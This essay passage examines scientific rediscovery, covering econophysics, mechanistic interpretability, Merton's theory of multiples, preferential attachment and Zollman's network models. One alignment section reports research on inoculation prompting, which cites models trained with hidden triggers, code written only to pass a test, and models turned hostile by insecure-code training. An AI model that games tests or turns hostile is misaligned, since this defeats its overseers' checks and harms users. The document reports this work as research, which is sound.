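Taking logarithms gives log P = log C − α · log x, so a power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Other distributions can also look straight over part of their range, so a researcher who draws the line by eye may see a power law that isn't there. *The Physics of Economics*, a blog post written more than a decade after the 2006 critique, said the critique "still stings". It mentioned this error first, then told physicists to read the literature. An economist who dismissed a physicist's power-law paper could have been objecting to the statistical error or to the neglect of earlier work.

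Physicists gave two different replies. *Econophysics, Statistical Mechanics Approach to* (2007) answered that the literature is too large for anyone to know all of it, and thanked economists for specific references. It then disputed one of them. A critic had complained that physicists studying incomes ignored the Kuznets hypothesis, which holds that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. But the same critic admitted that the large literature on the hypothesis was inconclusive, and the physicists had newer and more reliable data. The physicists had therefore overlooked an unresolved debate, which is less serious than overlooking a settled result.

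The physicist Joseph McCauley replied that he had long made many of the same criticisms, but he disagreed with parts of the critique and of its remedy. Rosser (2006), in a review of McCauley's book *Dynamics of Markets*, reports that McCauley argued in the reply that econophysics should replace economics altogether. If economics is mostly wrong, it matters less whether econophysicists have read it.

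Rosser, an economist, tested that view against McCauley's book. When McCauley challenged readers to find a single stable market, Rosser pointed to experiments, known to economists since 1962, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices and quickly settle on a stable one, with as few as three traders. McCauley also criticised smooth demand curves because nobody buys a fraction of a jacket, a problem economists already knew as "lumpiness". Rosser still found much of the book brilliant and thought its method for pricing options was a genuine contribution. He also expected economists to accept the physicists' point about power laws eventually. He was right to keep reading despite the gaps he found in McCauley's knowledge.

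He also wrote that McCauley was "not just the garden-variety econophysicist" who wanders ignorantly into economic data with a favourite model from physics. McCauley had read a good deal of economics, and the reviewer still felt the need to say that he was an exception, which is some evidence that a reputation for ignorance had spread from particular papers to the whole group.

Ten years after the critique, one of its four authors thought econophysics still had little influence on economists or policymakers. He said unfamiliarity with economics remained an obstacle, along with weak statistics and a failure to consider what policymakers want. *Econophysics* (2019), which asked whether the field was "still fringe after 30 years", instead criticised mainstream economists for relying on models of perfectly rational people until after the 2008 financial crisis. If economists were that attached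 to their models, citing their earlier work more thoroughly might not have won them over.

The same difficulty affects studies of how separate research communities are. Roytburg and Miller's 2025 analysis of co-authorship found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, but that separation could have many causes, including differences in topic and politics. To isolate the effect of rediscovery, researchers could give experts two versions of a paper, one of which presents a known result as new, and compare how they rate its other claims.

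### Why mechanistic interpretability grew anyway

Mechanistic interpretability drew the same complaints as econophysics and still prospered. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected social media posts about it by natural language processing researchers. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant work, and Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Tim Davidson was less hostile. He found it both exciting and concerning to watch the newcomers rediscover known mathematics in real time, and recommended a colleague's work so that they could "skip some steps".

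Meanwhile, charities linked to effective altruism gave the newer community millions of dollars in grants. A Cornell professor observed that incoming PhD students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Many researchers from the older community then began to call their own work mechanistic interpretability too. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives, since professors want students and funders want researchers to fund. They also credit the newcomers with making the whole subject popular.

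Students and funders judged the field differently from specialists. Many newcomers joined because they thought advanced AI might be catastrophic and hoped that understanding it would reduce the danger. A paper's failure to cite work from 2019 doesn't affect that reasoning, and most newcomers couldn't have noticed the omission. A field can therefore lose standing with the people best able to check its results while gaining it with others. Econophysicists needed specialists' respect more, because they wanted to change what economists thought.

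Rediscovery may instead have done some harm to the earlier researchers. Newcomers who learned about activation patching from Nanda's guide had no reason to cite the two groups that had used it earlier, and academics depend on citations for jobs and grants. Nobody in this dispute seems to have measured how many citations they lost. The newcomers' success also brought the earlier researchers benefits, including a larger audience and invitations to speak at the newcomers' meetings.

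## What does the study of multiple discovery show about redundancy?

Sociologists have studied repeated discovery for more than a century, and the most influential of them, Robert Merton, thought it benefited science. Most of their evidence concerns people who make the same discovery at about the same time. A young field that rediscovers an older field's results does so years later, so Merton's argument applies only if the benefits he described still occur after that delay.

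### From a list to a law

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions, from the calculus to the typewriter, that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn argued that inventions depend heavily on what a culture already has, so once people have boats and steam engines, someone will probably combine them. In most cases on the list, the independent discoveries came within a few years of each other, but some were late rediscoveries. Gregor Mendel reported his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists found them again in 1900.

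Merton went further in 1961. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton pointed to how much scientists worry about being first. In Merton's view, they worry because others are close to the same discovery, and a discovery has only one finder when its publication stops the others from finishing. Many discoveries that the chemist Henry Cavendish did not publish remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

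Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable is hard to test, because he could say of any discovery made only once that somebody else would eventually have made it. Merton (1963) qualified the claim in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed, so he conceded that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well.

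### What chance alone would produce

Multiples would turn up even if no discovery were inevitable. Imagine 1,000 results within reach, and 1,000 successful discoveries that land on them at random. Some results get several finders and others get none. If μ is the average number of finders per result, the Poisson distribution gives the share of results with exactly k finders:

P(k) = μᵏ · e^(−μ) / k!

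With μ = 1, about 37% of the results are never found, 37% are found once and 26% are found more than once. Merton's 1961 collection happens to contain 264 multiples, which is also the number this example predicts:

| Finders | Poisson, 1,000 results, μ = 1 | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

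In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton credits this model to Derek de Solla Price. Simonton reported in 1978 that it predicted almost all the variation in Merton's collection and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that a large share of possible discoveries fail completely, so scientific progress is largely not determined in advance.

You can estimate how many results nobody found from the counts of results found more than once. Under the Poisson model, the number of results with three finders divided by the number with two is μ/3, where μ is the mean number of finders per available result. Merton's figures give μ ≈ 0.85, which implies that about 43% of the available results were never found. Simonton suspected that the lists miss many multiples with few finders. If so, the true μ is lower and even more results went unfound.

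In the same model, enough extra effort to raise μ from 1 to 2 cuts the share of results nobody finds from 37% to 14%, and raising μ to 3 cuts it to 5%. Each increase also raises the share of work that repeats what someone else has done.

### Searching 40 million papers

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to replace lists compiled by hand with citation data. From more than 40 million journal articles, they picked out papers that had displaced the work they built on. To score a paper, they count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (Nᵢ), those that cite both (Nⱼ), and those that cite only its references (Nₖ):

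D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

If these numbers are 80, 20 and 50, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means nearly everyone cites the new paper but not its sources.

The team kept 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. When several of these shared the same most-cited reference, it counted them as a multiple. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s, using different formal systems, and Li and colleagues treat either version as a possible substitute for the other.

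The number of finders per multiple had a long tail, with large groups much more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. The team found the same pattern in Merton's collection, in Simonton's, and in 880 multiples from a database of protein structures. (They put Simonton's collection at 1,434 cases, while his 1979 abstract mentions 579, so the larger figure may come from later work.) The long tail is compatible with the good fit Simonton reported. In the table above, the Poisson predictions are close to Merton's figures up to four finders, but beyond that they give 4 cases where he had 17.

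Li and colleagues think their results support Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable, but a long tail could equally suggest that they are not. One likely cause of a long tail is that some problems attract many more researchers than others. Suppose half the available results have an average of 1.8 finders and the other half 0.2. The overall average is still 1, but the number of results with five or more finders rises from 4 to about 18 in 1,000. The share that nobody finds also rises, from 37% to 49%, because so much of the effort goes to the popular half.

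The method also has trouble detecting rediscovery across disciplines, the kind that matters most for young fields. Researchers in different disciplines usually cite different literature, so they won't share a most-cited reference. The method would probably miss preferential attachment, a rule of network growth that Price described in 1976 and physicists found again in 1999. It also excludes originals with fewer than 100 citations, and obscure originals are the easiest for later researchers to overlook.

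Other pairs may not be multiple discoveries, because sharing a reference doesn't prove that two papers found the same thing or that their authors worked independently. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed DNA's double helix independently in 1953, but James Watson and Francis Crick had used Franklin's data to build their model. A high D can also mean that later authors have never heard of the older work. The team doubts this happens much, since scientists learn to find and cite the original literature. But the medical trials cited about a fifth of their predecessors, which suggests it happens more than the team thinks.

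### How common are multiples?

A list of multiple discoveries shows that they happen but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that also count discoveries made only once. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If people were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten to a result over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where teams deposit protein models confidentially before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working on them independently.

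By contrast, the Poisson example implies that 42% of the results that are found have more than one finder. Part of the difference arises because publication stops people who might have been second. Fame also contributes, because list makers draw on well-known discoveries and important problems attract more people. Papers on proteins that several teams worked on received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others.

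Clancy used such rates to estimate how likely a result is to stay unpublished if its first finder abandons it. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody has done so after 20 years. For an important result with a 10% annual chance, that falls to 12%. He concluded that there is a lot of redundancy for the most important ideas and very little for the details. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most likely to be lost, because few people are looking for them.

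### When are two discoveries the same?

All these counts depend on how similar two findings must be to be treated as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas said their most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey had contributed such different things. But they kept the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, even though Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked it out in more scientific detail than Immanuel Kant.

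Their list credits five people with the law of conservation of energy. The historian Thomas Kuhn examined that case in 1959 and argued that no two of them had said the same thing. Their papers look alike to a modern reader, who already knows the law they contributed to. *Multiple Discovery*, an encyclopedia article from 1999, mentions a 1990s discovery usually credited to groups at IBM and NEC, despite evidence that Russian researchers had reported it in the 1950s. This appears to be the discovery of carbon nanotubes. If so, the match is partial, because the IBM and NEC groups made tubes with walls one atom thick, while the Russian images showed much thicker ones.

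This criticism weakens the argument that discoveries are inevitable. If Harvey had died young, someone else might have found something related but less useful. The criticism also weakens the complaint that rediscovery wastes effort, since two people whose results differ have not done all the same work.

### Merton's case for redundancy

Merton called multiple discoveries "redundant, but not necessarily superfluous". He thought that people who called duplicated research wasteful were confusing two meanings of "redundant", which can mean either more than the minimum or safe to do without. In his account, multiple discoveries make it more likely that someone solves a problem at all, that other scientists take up the solution promptly, and that the solution is true.

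The first of these benefits is a form of insurance. If a team has a 20% chance of solving a problem, five independent teams have a

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

chance that at least one succeeds. Ten teams have an 89% chance and fifteen have 96%, so each new team adds less than the one before. Merton wanted to find the point at which further attempts barely help, and admitted that he was far from solving this problem. He made an exception for routine problems, which will yield to anyone who works on them seriously. For harder ones, he warned that funders who pay for a single team to avoid duplication may end up with no solution.

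The calculation holds only if the teams fail for separate reasons. If all five use the same approach, and that approach has a 20% chance of being workable, their combined chance of success is at most 20%.

Redundancy is also worth little as insurance once the people who need a result can readily look it up, because a sixth team that derives it doesn't improve their chance of having it. Redundancy is worth more in a field whose members are unlikely to find the original paper. If they have a 10% chance of finding it, an independent attempt with a 20% chance of success raises the field's chance of getting the result to 28%. But a good search might raise it further with less effort.

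Faster uptake matters when a result is in print but has had no effect. Merton compared a neglected discovery to a signal lost in noise, which someone has to send again. Mendel's work had little influence for 35 years, and biologists took it up quickly after the three botanists reported similar results. However, someone who knows of the original work can provide the same benefit. A reader who found Mendel's paper in 1880, repeated his crosses and publicised them could have drawn attention to his work 20 years sooner.

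Repeated discovery doesn't guarantee that a field will take up an idea either, and the study of multiples is itself an example. Merton found that people, including Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, had been noticing multiple discoveries for centuries. Yet the idea had hardly developed, as though "permanently condemned to repetition without extension".

Confirmation is different because it can depend on the second researcher not knowing the original result. Someone who has read an argument may repeat its mistakes. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a researcher who studies the question would arrive at it 50% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. When one researcher arrives at it, the probability that it is true rises to 91%. When a second does so independently, the probability rises to 99%. But if the second relies on the same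 assumptions and would have reached the same answer whether or not the claim was true, the probability stays at 91%.

Merton acknowledged that people have sometimes reached the same error independently. Ogburn and Thomas's list contains at least two such errors. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe and Lorenz Oken concluded that the skull consists of modified vertebrae, and Erasmus Darwin and Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that animals pass on characteristics they acquire. The members of each pair were contemporaries and shared many of their period's ideas about nature. Researchers can also get the benefit of independent rediscovery on purpose, by asking a colleague to work on the question without telling them the published answer.

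### Two pairs of papers in alignment research

Separate groups of alignment researchers have made several of the same discoveries at nearly the same time. In mid-September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted a paper that applied sparse autoencoders to language models. About three weeks later, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar one. Three weeks is too short for the second project to have been a response to the first paper.

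The two teams produced their results separately, but they had a common starting point. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic discussed this general approach in a paper on superposition. That December, Lee Sharkey, later one of Cunningham's co-authors, posted early results with sparse autoencoders on the Alignment Forum. Another group had applied a related method to a language model in 2021.

Cunningham's team compared the autoencoder's features with those from older methods, on models with up to 410 million parameters. Bricken's team studied a single tiny model much more closely. They broke the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, examined many by hand, and found that a larger autoencoder splits broad features into narrower ones. They also found similar features in separately trained models.

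Together, the papers made it more credible that the method yields interpretable features. They were much weaker evidence that the features would be useful, because both teams judged success largely by interpretability. A third team using the same criterion would have added little.

The other pair appeared within days of each other in early October 2025. Both are about inoculation prompting, a way to train a model on data that contains some unwanted behaviour. You add an instruction that asks for the behaviour during training, then leave the instruction out afterwards. The model learns to behave that way when told to, and does so less often otherwise. In one example, the training answers are all in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts say that the model always speaks Spanish, it learns to use capitals but still answers in English without that instruction.

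That example comes from Daniel Tan and colleagues, who also used the method against hidden triggers in training data and against the wider misbehaviour that results from training a model on a narrow bad habit. Nevan Wichers and colleagues, whose paper came slightly later, tested it on other problems, such as code written to pass a particular test without solving the task. As a practical rule, they added that the instructions that best bring out the bad behaviour before training tend to work best during it.

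The papers have no authors in common, but both titles begin with "Inoculation Prompting", so the teams had almost certainly been in contact before publishing. They may still have had the idea separately. The idea also had a recent precedent. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became hostile on unrelated subjects. This didn't happen when the training prompts said that the code was for a computer security class.

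In both cases, losing one paper would have delayed the central idea by a few weeks at most. The field would have gone without the second team's additional experiments for longer. Those experiments came from having two groups at work, and would have been just as valuable if the groups had known about each other from the start.

### Results that nobody rediscovers

Rates of simultaneous discovery are a poor guide to how often late rediscovery happens. They depend on how many people are working on a problem at once, whereas late rediscovery depends on whether people look for the earlier work and can recognise it. Clancy notes that the people most capable of rediscovering a published result are also the most likely to have heard of it. But publication doesn't always reach them. He reports that when the US patent office began to publish applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it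 granted a patent, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5–15%. Some of the remaining overlap must have come from inventors who filed before they could have seen the earlier application, and some from inventors who didn't search or searched badly.

Of redundancy's benefits, insurance against failure applies least to late rediscovery, since someone has already solved the problem. Redundancy can do more to help a result get adopted, because a young field may listen to its own members when it would never read an older field's journals. A rediscovery decades later could even provide stronger confirmation than a simultaneous one, if the later researcher used different methods and started from different assumptions. That confirmation is most useful for an uncertain empirical claim and adds very little to a theorem whose proof many people have already checked.

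The study of multiples also suggests that researchers cut off from each other can stay stuck on problems others have already worked on, a harm that lists of rediscoveries can't show. During the First World War, citations to papers from the opposing side fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the topics that scientists on each side worked on drifted apart. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans barely studied. Clancy quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then learned from a Soviet colleague that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

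If isolated groups reliably repeated each other's discoveries, Diaconis would probably have found an American who could help. Alignment research is far less cut off than American mathematics was, but its members could also miss results they need wherever they don't read an older field. Critics can point to the results that forum writers have rediscovered, but results that the writers needed and never found are much harder to count, and there may be more of them.

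## Can a rediscovery improve on the original?

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, defended revisiting known ideas in a LessWrong post. Someone had complained that the site's bloggers rediscover famous philosophers' ideas and pretend to have found them first. The naive response, Shimi wrote, is that restating a known result adds nothing, because we already have the knowledge.

That response assumes that people see everything that follows from what they know. But you can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Shimi similarly argued that nobody draws every lesson their data would support. A new formulation can make it easier to see consequences that the old one already implied. He thought people undervalue reformulation because they credit the first thinker with a clarity that later writers supplied. A reader later cited his argument to defend the interpretability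 researchers whom Casper had accused of reinvention.

### Newton's mechanics rewritten

Shimi's main example is classical mechanics. In Newton's version, you find the forces on an object and work out how they accelerate it. Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton later rewrote the theory in terms of energy. For a pendulum, Newton's method has to include the pull of the rod, even though the rod only keeps the weight on its circle. In Lagrange's method you describe the pendulum by its angle θ and write down its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. If the weight has mass m, the rod has length l and g is the strength of gravity, this is

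L = ½ m l² (dθ/dt)² + m g l cos θ

One general rule then turns L into the equation of motion:

d²θ/dt² = −(g/l) sin θ

The pull of the rod never enters the calculation. You can also get the same equation from the action, which is L added up over time. The pendulum follows a path for which any slight change leaves the action almost unchanged. Edge's *The Principle of Least Action* credits Euler and Lagrange with discovering that all of Newtonian physics follows from such a principle. It describes the action as always minimal, but physics needs only the weaker condition. Quantum mechanics later used both Hamilton's energy function and the action, so the new formulations proved useful far beyond the problems Newton had solved.

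This is good evidence that reframing can help, but Lagrange and Hamilton both knew Newton's mechanics. Lagrange described the action principle of his day as a consequence of the laws of mechanics. Knowing the original let them check that the new equations gave the same answers.

Two of Shimi's other examples also come from people who knew the earlier work. Lagrange introduced the potential, a function from which you can calculate every gravitational force in a system, to shorten calculations with Newton's law. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the term "exaptation", meaning the evolution of a new use for an existing trait, in a 1982 paper that discussed Darwin's treatment of the subject. Shimi explains why a new formulation can help, but gives no reason to think its inventor is better off not knowing the old one.

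### Four versions of one model

One late rediscovery in network science came in 1999, when the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert tried to explain why a few web pages have vast numbers of links and most have hardly any. They proposed that new pages tend to link to pages that already have many links, and called this preferential attachment. Their paper cited neither Herbert Simon nor Derek de Solla Price, who had both already published versions of the model. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis* traces the model back to the statistician Udny Yule in 1925.

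Yule was studying genera, the groups into which biologists sort species. Most genera contain very few species and a few contain a great many. He supposed that each species gives rise to new species of the same genus at a rate s, and that each genus gives rise to new genera at a rate g. A genus of age t then has about e^(st) species, while the share of genera that old falls in proportion to e^(−gt). Combining the two gives a power law, in which the share of genera with n species is roughly proportional to

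n^−(1 + g/s)

The botanist John Willis's data had an exponent of about 1.5, which fits if g is half of s.

Simon applied the idea to word counts in 1955. Suppose a book has reached N words. With probability α, the next word is one that hasn't appeared before. Otherwise it repeats an old word, and the chance of repeating a particular word is proportional to the number of times it has already appeared. On average, the number of appearances K of a given word grows at the rate

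dK/dN = (1 − α) K/N

If we ignore chance, a word that first appeared at position M has K = (N/M)^(1−α) appearances by position N. It therefore has more than K appearances if M is less than N · K^(−1/(1−α)). New words arrive at a steady rate, so the share of words with more than K appearances is K^(−1/(1−α)). The share with exactly K falls one power faster, so it is roughly proportional to K^(−γ), where

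γ = 1 + 1/(1 − α)

New words are rare in a long book, so α is small and γ is close to 2, as it is in real texts.

Price used Simon's model in 1976 to explain why a few scientific papers collect most of the citations. Each new paper cites m earlier ones, and we count its publication as a first citation so that later authors have some chance of choosing it. One citation in every m + 1 therefore goes to a new paper, so α = 1/(m + 1), and Simon's formula gives γ = 2 + 1/m.

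In Barabási and Albert's simplest network, each step adds one node and links it to one existing node. The chance of choosing a node is proportional to its number of links. To see that this is Simon's model, write down the names of the nodes at the two ends of every new link, as if they were words in a book. One name is always new, and the other repeats an old name in proportion to how often it has already appeared. Half the words are therefore new, so α = 1/2 and

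γ = 1 + 1/(1 − ½) = 3

which is the exponent Barabási and Albert found. New and old names alternate here, whereas Simon's new words arrive at random, but this makes no difference to the exponent in a large network.

| Model | Items | What they accumulate | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yule, 1925 | Genera | Species | 1 + g/s |
| Simon, 1955 | Distinct words | Appearances | 1 + 1/(1 − α) |
| Price, 1976 | Papers | Citations | 2 + 1/m |
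| Barabási and Albert, 1999 | Nodes | Links | 3 |

Only the last of these three later versions was a rediscovery. The other two came from people who knew the earlier work and saw a new use for it. Simon named the resulting distribution after Yule, and Price built openly on Simon's work.

### A long list of reinventions

Simkin and Roychowdhury found the same pattern across related parts of probability. They counted a case only when the later researcher reached the same result in much the same way, which is why they treat Yule's and Simon's models as separate discoveries. These are some of the entries in their list:

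| Result | First found | Found again |
|---|---|---|
| Branching process | Bienaymé and Cournot, 1845–47 | At least six times, from Galton and Watson (1873–75) to Hawkins and Ulam (1944) |
| Urn model | Markov, 1907 | Eggenberger and Pólya, 1923 |
| Power law of word frequencies | Estoup, before 1916 | Condon, 1928; Zipf, 1935 |
| Yule's process | Yule, 1925 | Fermi, 1949; Huberman and Adamic, 1999 |
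| Random graph | Flory, 1941 | Erdős and Rényi, 1960 |
| Champernowne's model of incomes | Champernowne, 1953 | Levy and Solomon, 1996 |
| Simon's process | Simon, 1955 | Günter and colleagues, 1992; Barabási and Albert, 1999 |
| Power law of citations | Price, 1965 | Silagadze, 1997; Redner, 1998 |

The first row includes a rediscovery that was both better and worse than the original. Francis Galton and Henry Watson asked how likely a family name is to die out. If p(n) is the probability that a man has n sons, Watson's method was to write

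f(z) = p(0) + p(1)z + p(2)z² + …

and solve q = f(q) for the probability q of extinction. Suppose a quarter of men have no sons and the rest have two. Then q = ¼ + ¾q², which has the solutions 1 and ⅓. The value 1 is always a solution, and Watson wrongly concluded that every family name must eventually disappear. The right answer here is ⅓. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had already seen in 1845 that a name can last indefinitely if men have more than one son on average. Watson's function became a standard tool for such problems, but anyone who relied on his paper alone would have learned a false result.

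### What the network version added

In Simon's model, words have no connections to one another, so the model describes only how often each word appears. When the items are nodes in a network, you can also ask how easily something travels between them. Highly connected nodes, or hubs, matter because so many routes pass through them.

In 2000 Albert, Barabási and Hawoong Jeong simulated damage to such networks. Removing 5% of the nodes at random barely changed the average distance between the rest, because most nodes have few links and few paths run through them. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled that distance. This result has no counterpart in a model of word counts.

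Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani then studied the spread of viruses. In their model, an infection persists only if it passes along each link fast enough, relative to the rate of recovery. The threshold is about

⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where k is a node's number of links and the brackets denote averages. If everyone has four contacts, the threshold is 4/16, or 1/4. If 90% of people have two contacts and 10% have 22, the average is still four, but the threshold drops to 4/52, or 1/13. In a network with an exponent of 3, ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network does, so the threshold shrinks towards zero. Even a feebly infectious virus could persist in a large enough network of this kind.

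However, part of this result was also a rediscovery. While studying HIV in the 1980s, the epidemiologists Robert May and Roy Anderson had worked out that its spread depends on

m + σ²/m

where m is the average number of sexual partners and σ² the variance. In the example above, this is 4 + 36/4 = 13, the reciprocal of the network threshold. The physicists' new contribution was to show how low the threshold could fall in a network with a power law.

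None of this required ignorance of Simon or Price. Price had been studying citation networks since the 1960s. A physicist who had read him and had data on the web could have taken the same steps, starting from a correct model. At most, ignorance may have contributed publicity. An article that presented preferential attachment as a 44-year-old model with a new application might have attracted fewer people to the field, although it's impossible to know.

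### What it missed

Simon had solved his model exactly. With α = ½, his solution puts the share of nodes with K links at

4 / [K(K + 1)(K + 2)]

so two-thirds of nodes have one link and a sixth have two. Barabási and Albert used a shortcut that ignores chance, which gives 2/K³. For large K, the exact share is close to 4/K³, so the shortcut gets the exponent right but predicts only half as many hubs. Other physicists derived the exact formula within about a year. Yule had used the same kind of shortcut in 1925, but he had given an exact solution as well.

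Simon's model was also more flexible. Measurements of the web had given an exponent of about 2.1 for incoming links, while the basic network model always gives 3. Simon's formula gives 2.1 if α, the probability that the next word is new, is about one in eleven. In 2001, Stefan Bornholdt and Holger Ebel pointed out the equivalence of the two models and the better fit of Simon's. Physicists had been extending the network model to produce other exponents, and some of this work was unnecessary. Simkin and Roychowdhury note that Simon had already devised one of these extensions, in which α falls as the network grows.

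The older literature also contained a warning that power laws have many possible causes. In 1957 the psychologist George Miller imagined a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random, with an 18% chance of hitting the space bar. If you rank the resulting "words" by frequency, their frequency falls with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.06, close to the figure for real English. Since the monkey has no preference for words it has already used, a power law in the data is weak evidence for preferential attachment.

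Economists had learned that the power law itself can be uncertain. In David Champernowne's 1953 model, people's incomes rise or fall by random percentages but can't go below a minimum, which produces a power law. Without the minimum, the same kind of process tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of income follows a bell curve. Econophysicists could mistake this distribution, among others, for a power law.

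Network scientists had the same argument later. In 2019 Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly 1,000 real networks and found the strongest level of evidence for a power law in only about 4% of them. A lognormal distribution fitted most of the networks at least as well as a power law. Other researchers replied that the criteria were too strict. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues allowed departures from an exact power law among nodes with few links, and concluded that networks fitting this looser definition were not rare. The dispute depends partly on definitions, but it still matters to the claim about viruses, because the threshold approaches zero only if enough nodes have extremely large numbers of links.

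Reading Champernowne might have led network scientists to compare alternative distributions from the start instead of two decades later, though it would not have settled any of this.

### Does knowing an answer make others harder to see?

Preferential attachment gives little support to the idea that ignorance helps. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins tested a related idea directly by asking people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, you can get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first once and the third twice. After several problems that this method solved, he gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. The same method works, but it is shorter to fill the first jar and pour off 3. Most of those who had practised the long method used it again, while nearly everyone who had not practised it found the short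 one.

Later experiments tested how seeing examples affects new designs. David Jansson and Steven Smith (1991) asked engineers to design objects such as a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them a flawed design first. Those who had seen it used more of its features, including some that the instructions prohibited. In 1993 Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher had students invent creatures from another planet. Students who had seen examples with four legs, antennae and a tail drew more creatures with these features, even when told to make theirs as different as possible.

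The participants couldn't set aside the examples they had seen, which is the best evidence that ignorance itself can be useful. It weakens the assumption that a researcher who reads the original can always put it out of mind. But the tasks were short, and a drawing that differs from an example isn't necessarily better. In a 2015 meta-analysis of design studies by Ut Na Sio and colleagues, examples narrowed the range of ideas people considered, but a few unusual ones could make the ideas more original. A researcher can also get much of the benefit by attempting the problem for a few weeks before reading the original.

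### Zollman's case for less communication

A group could benefit from ignorance even if its members don't. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that a simulated group of scientists was sometimes more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, but the more reliable groups took longer to reach the right conclusion.

In the model, scientists choose between treatment A, which they know works half the time, and treatment B, which works 50.1% of the time. They know only that B's success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every scientist gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment they think is better, then updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

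With so small a difference, B will succeed fewer than 500 times in about 46% of batches. An unlucky run can persuade a scientist to switch to A, and using A provides no new evidence about B. If everyone switches, the group therefore stays wrong for good. When all the scientists see all the results, the same bad luck can lead them all to abandon B at once. If they sit in a ring and hear only from their two neighbours, a few are likely to keep testing B long enough to win the others back.

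Zollman (2009) illustrated the danger with peptic ulcers. Some doctors suspected in the 19th century that bacteria caused them. Then a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. If fewer people had trusted the 1954 study, someone might have kept looking. Zollman said the group needs "transient diversity", a range of approaches that lasts long enough for scientists to test them and then gives way to agreement. Stubborn scientists can also provide this diversity. But Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes his warning that combining stubbornness with poor communication does worse than either alone, because the diversity becomes "too stable".

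*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings. For ten scientists with 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the truth in 99.12% of runs. The ring reached it in every run but took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

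Less communication therefore helped only when learning was hard, with few scientists, small batches of data and treatments that were difficult to tell apart. In their 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", but the published version is milder. Less communication never became a disadvantage in their main simulations, and they mention an experiment in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better at difficult searches. Even when learning is hard, they thought there were better remedies that let everyone use all the data, such as scientists who keep exploring both options, or a higher standard of evidence before anyone drops one.

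*Better than best* describes another remedy. In its simulations, groups whose members each copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. The random copiers stayed diverse without anyone hiding results. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that the mechanisms that produce diversity can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

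Alignment theory arguably resembles the hard cases, because it has few researchers and little decisive data. But Zollman's scientists lack their colleagues' noisy, current results, while a forum writer who has not read an older field often lacks a proof or a counterexample. Proofs and counterexamples don't become less reliable when more people hear of them. Isolation is more likely to help where the older field has settled on a mistaken view, as doctors did with ulcers. Even then, an isolated group can correct the others only if it eventually talks to them, just as the scientists in Zollman's ring succeed because news of B's success eventually reaches everyone.

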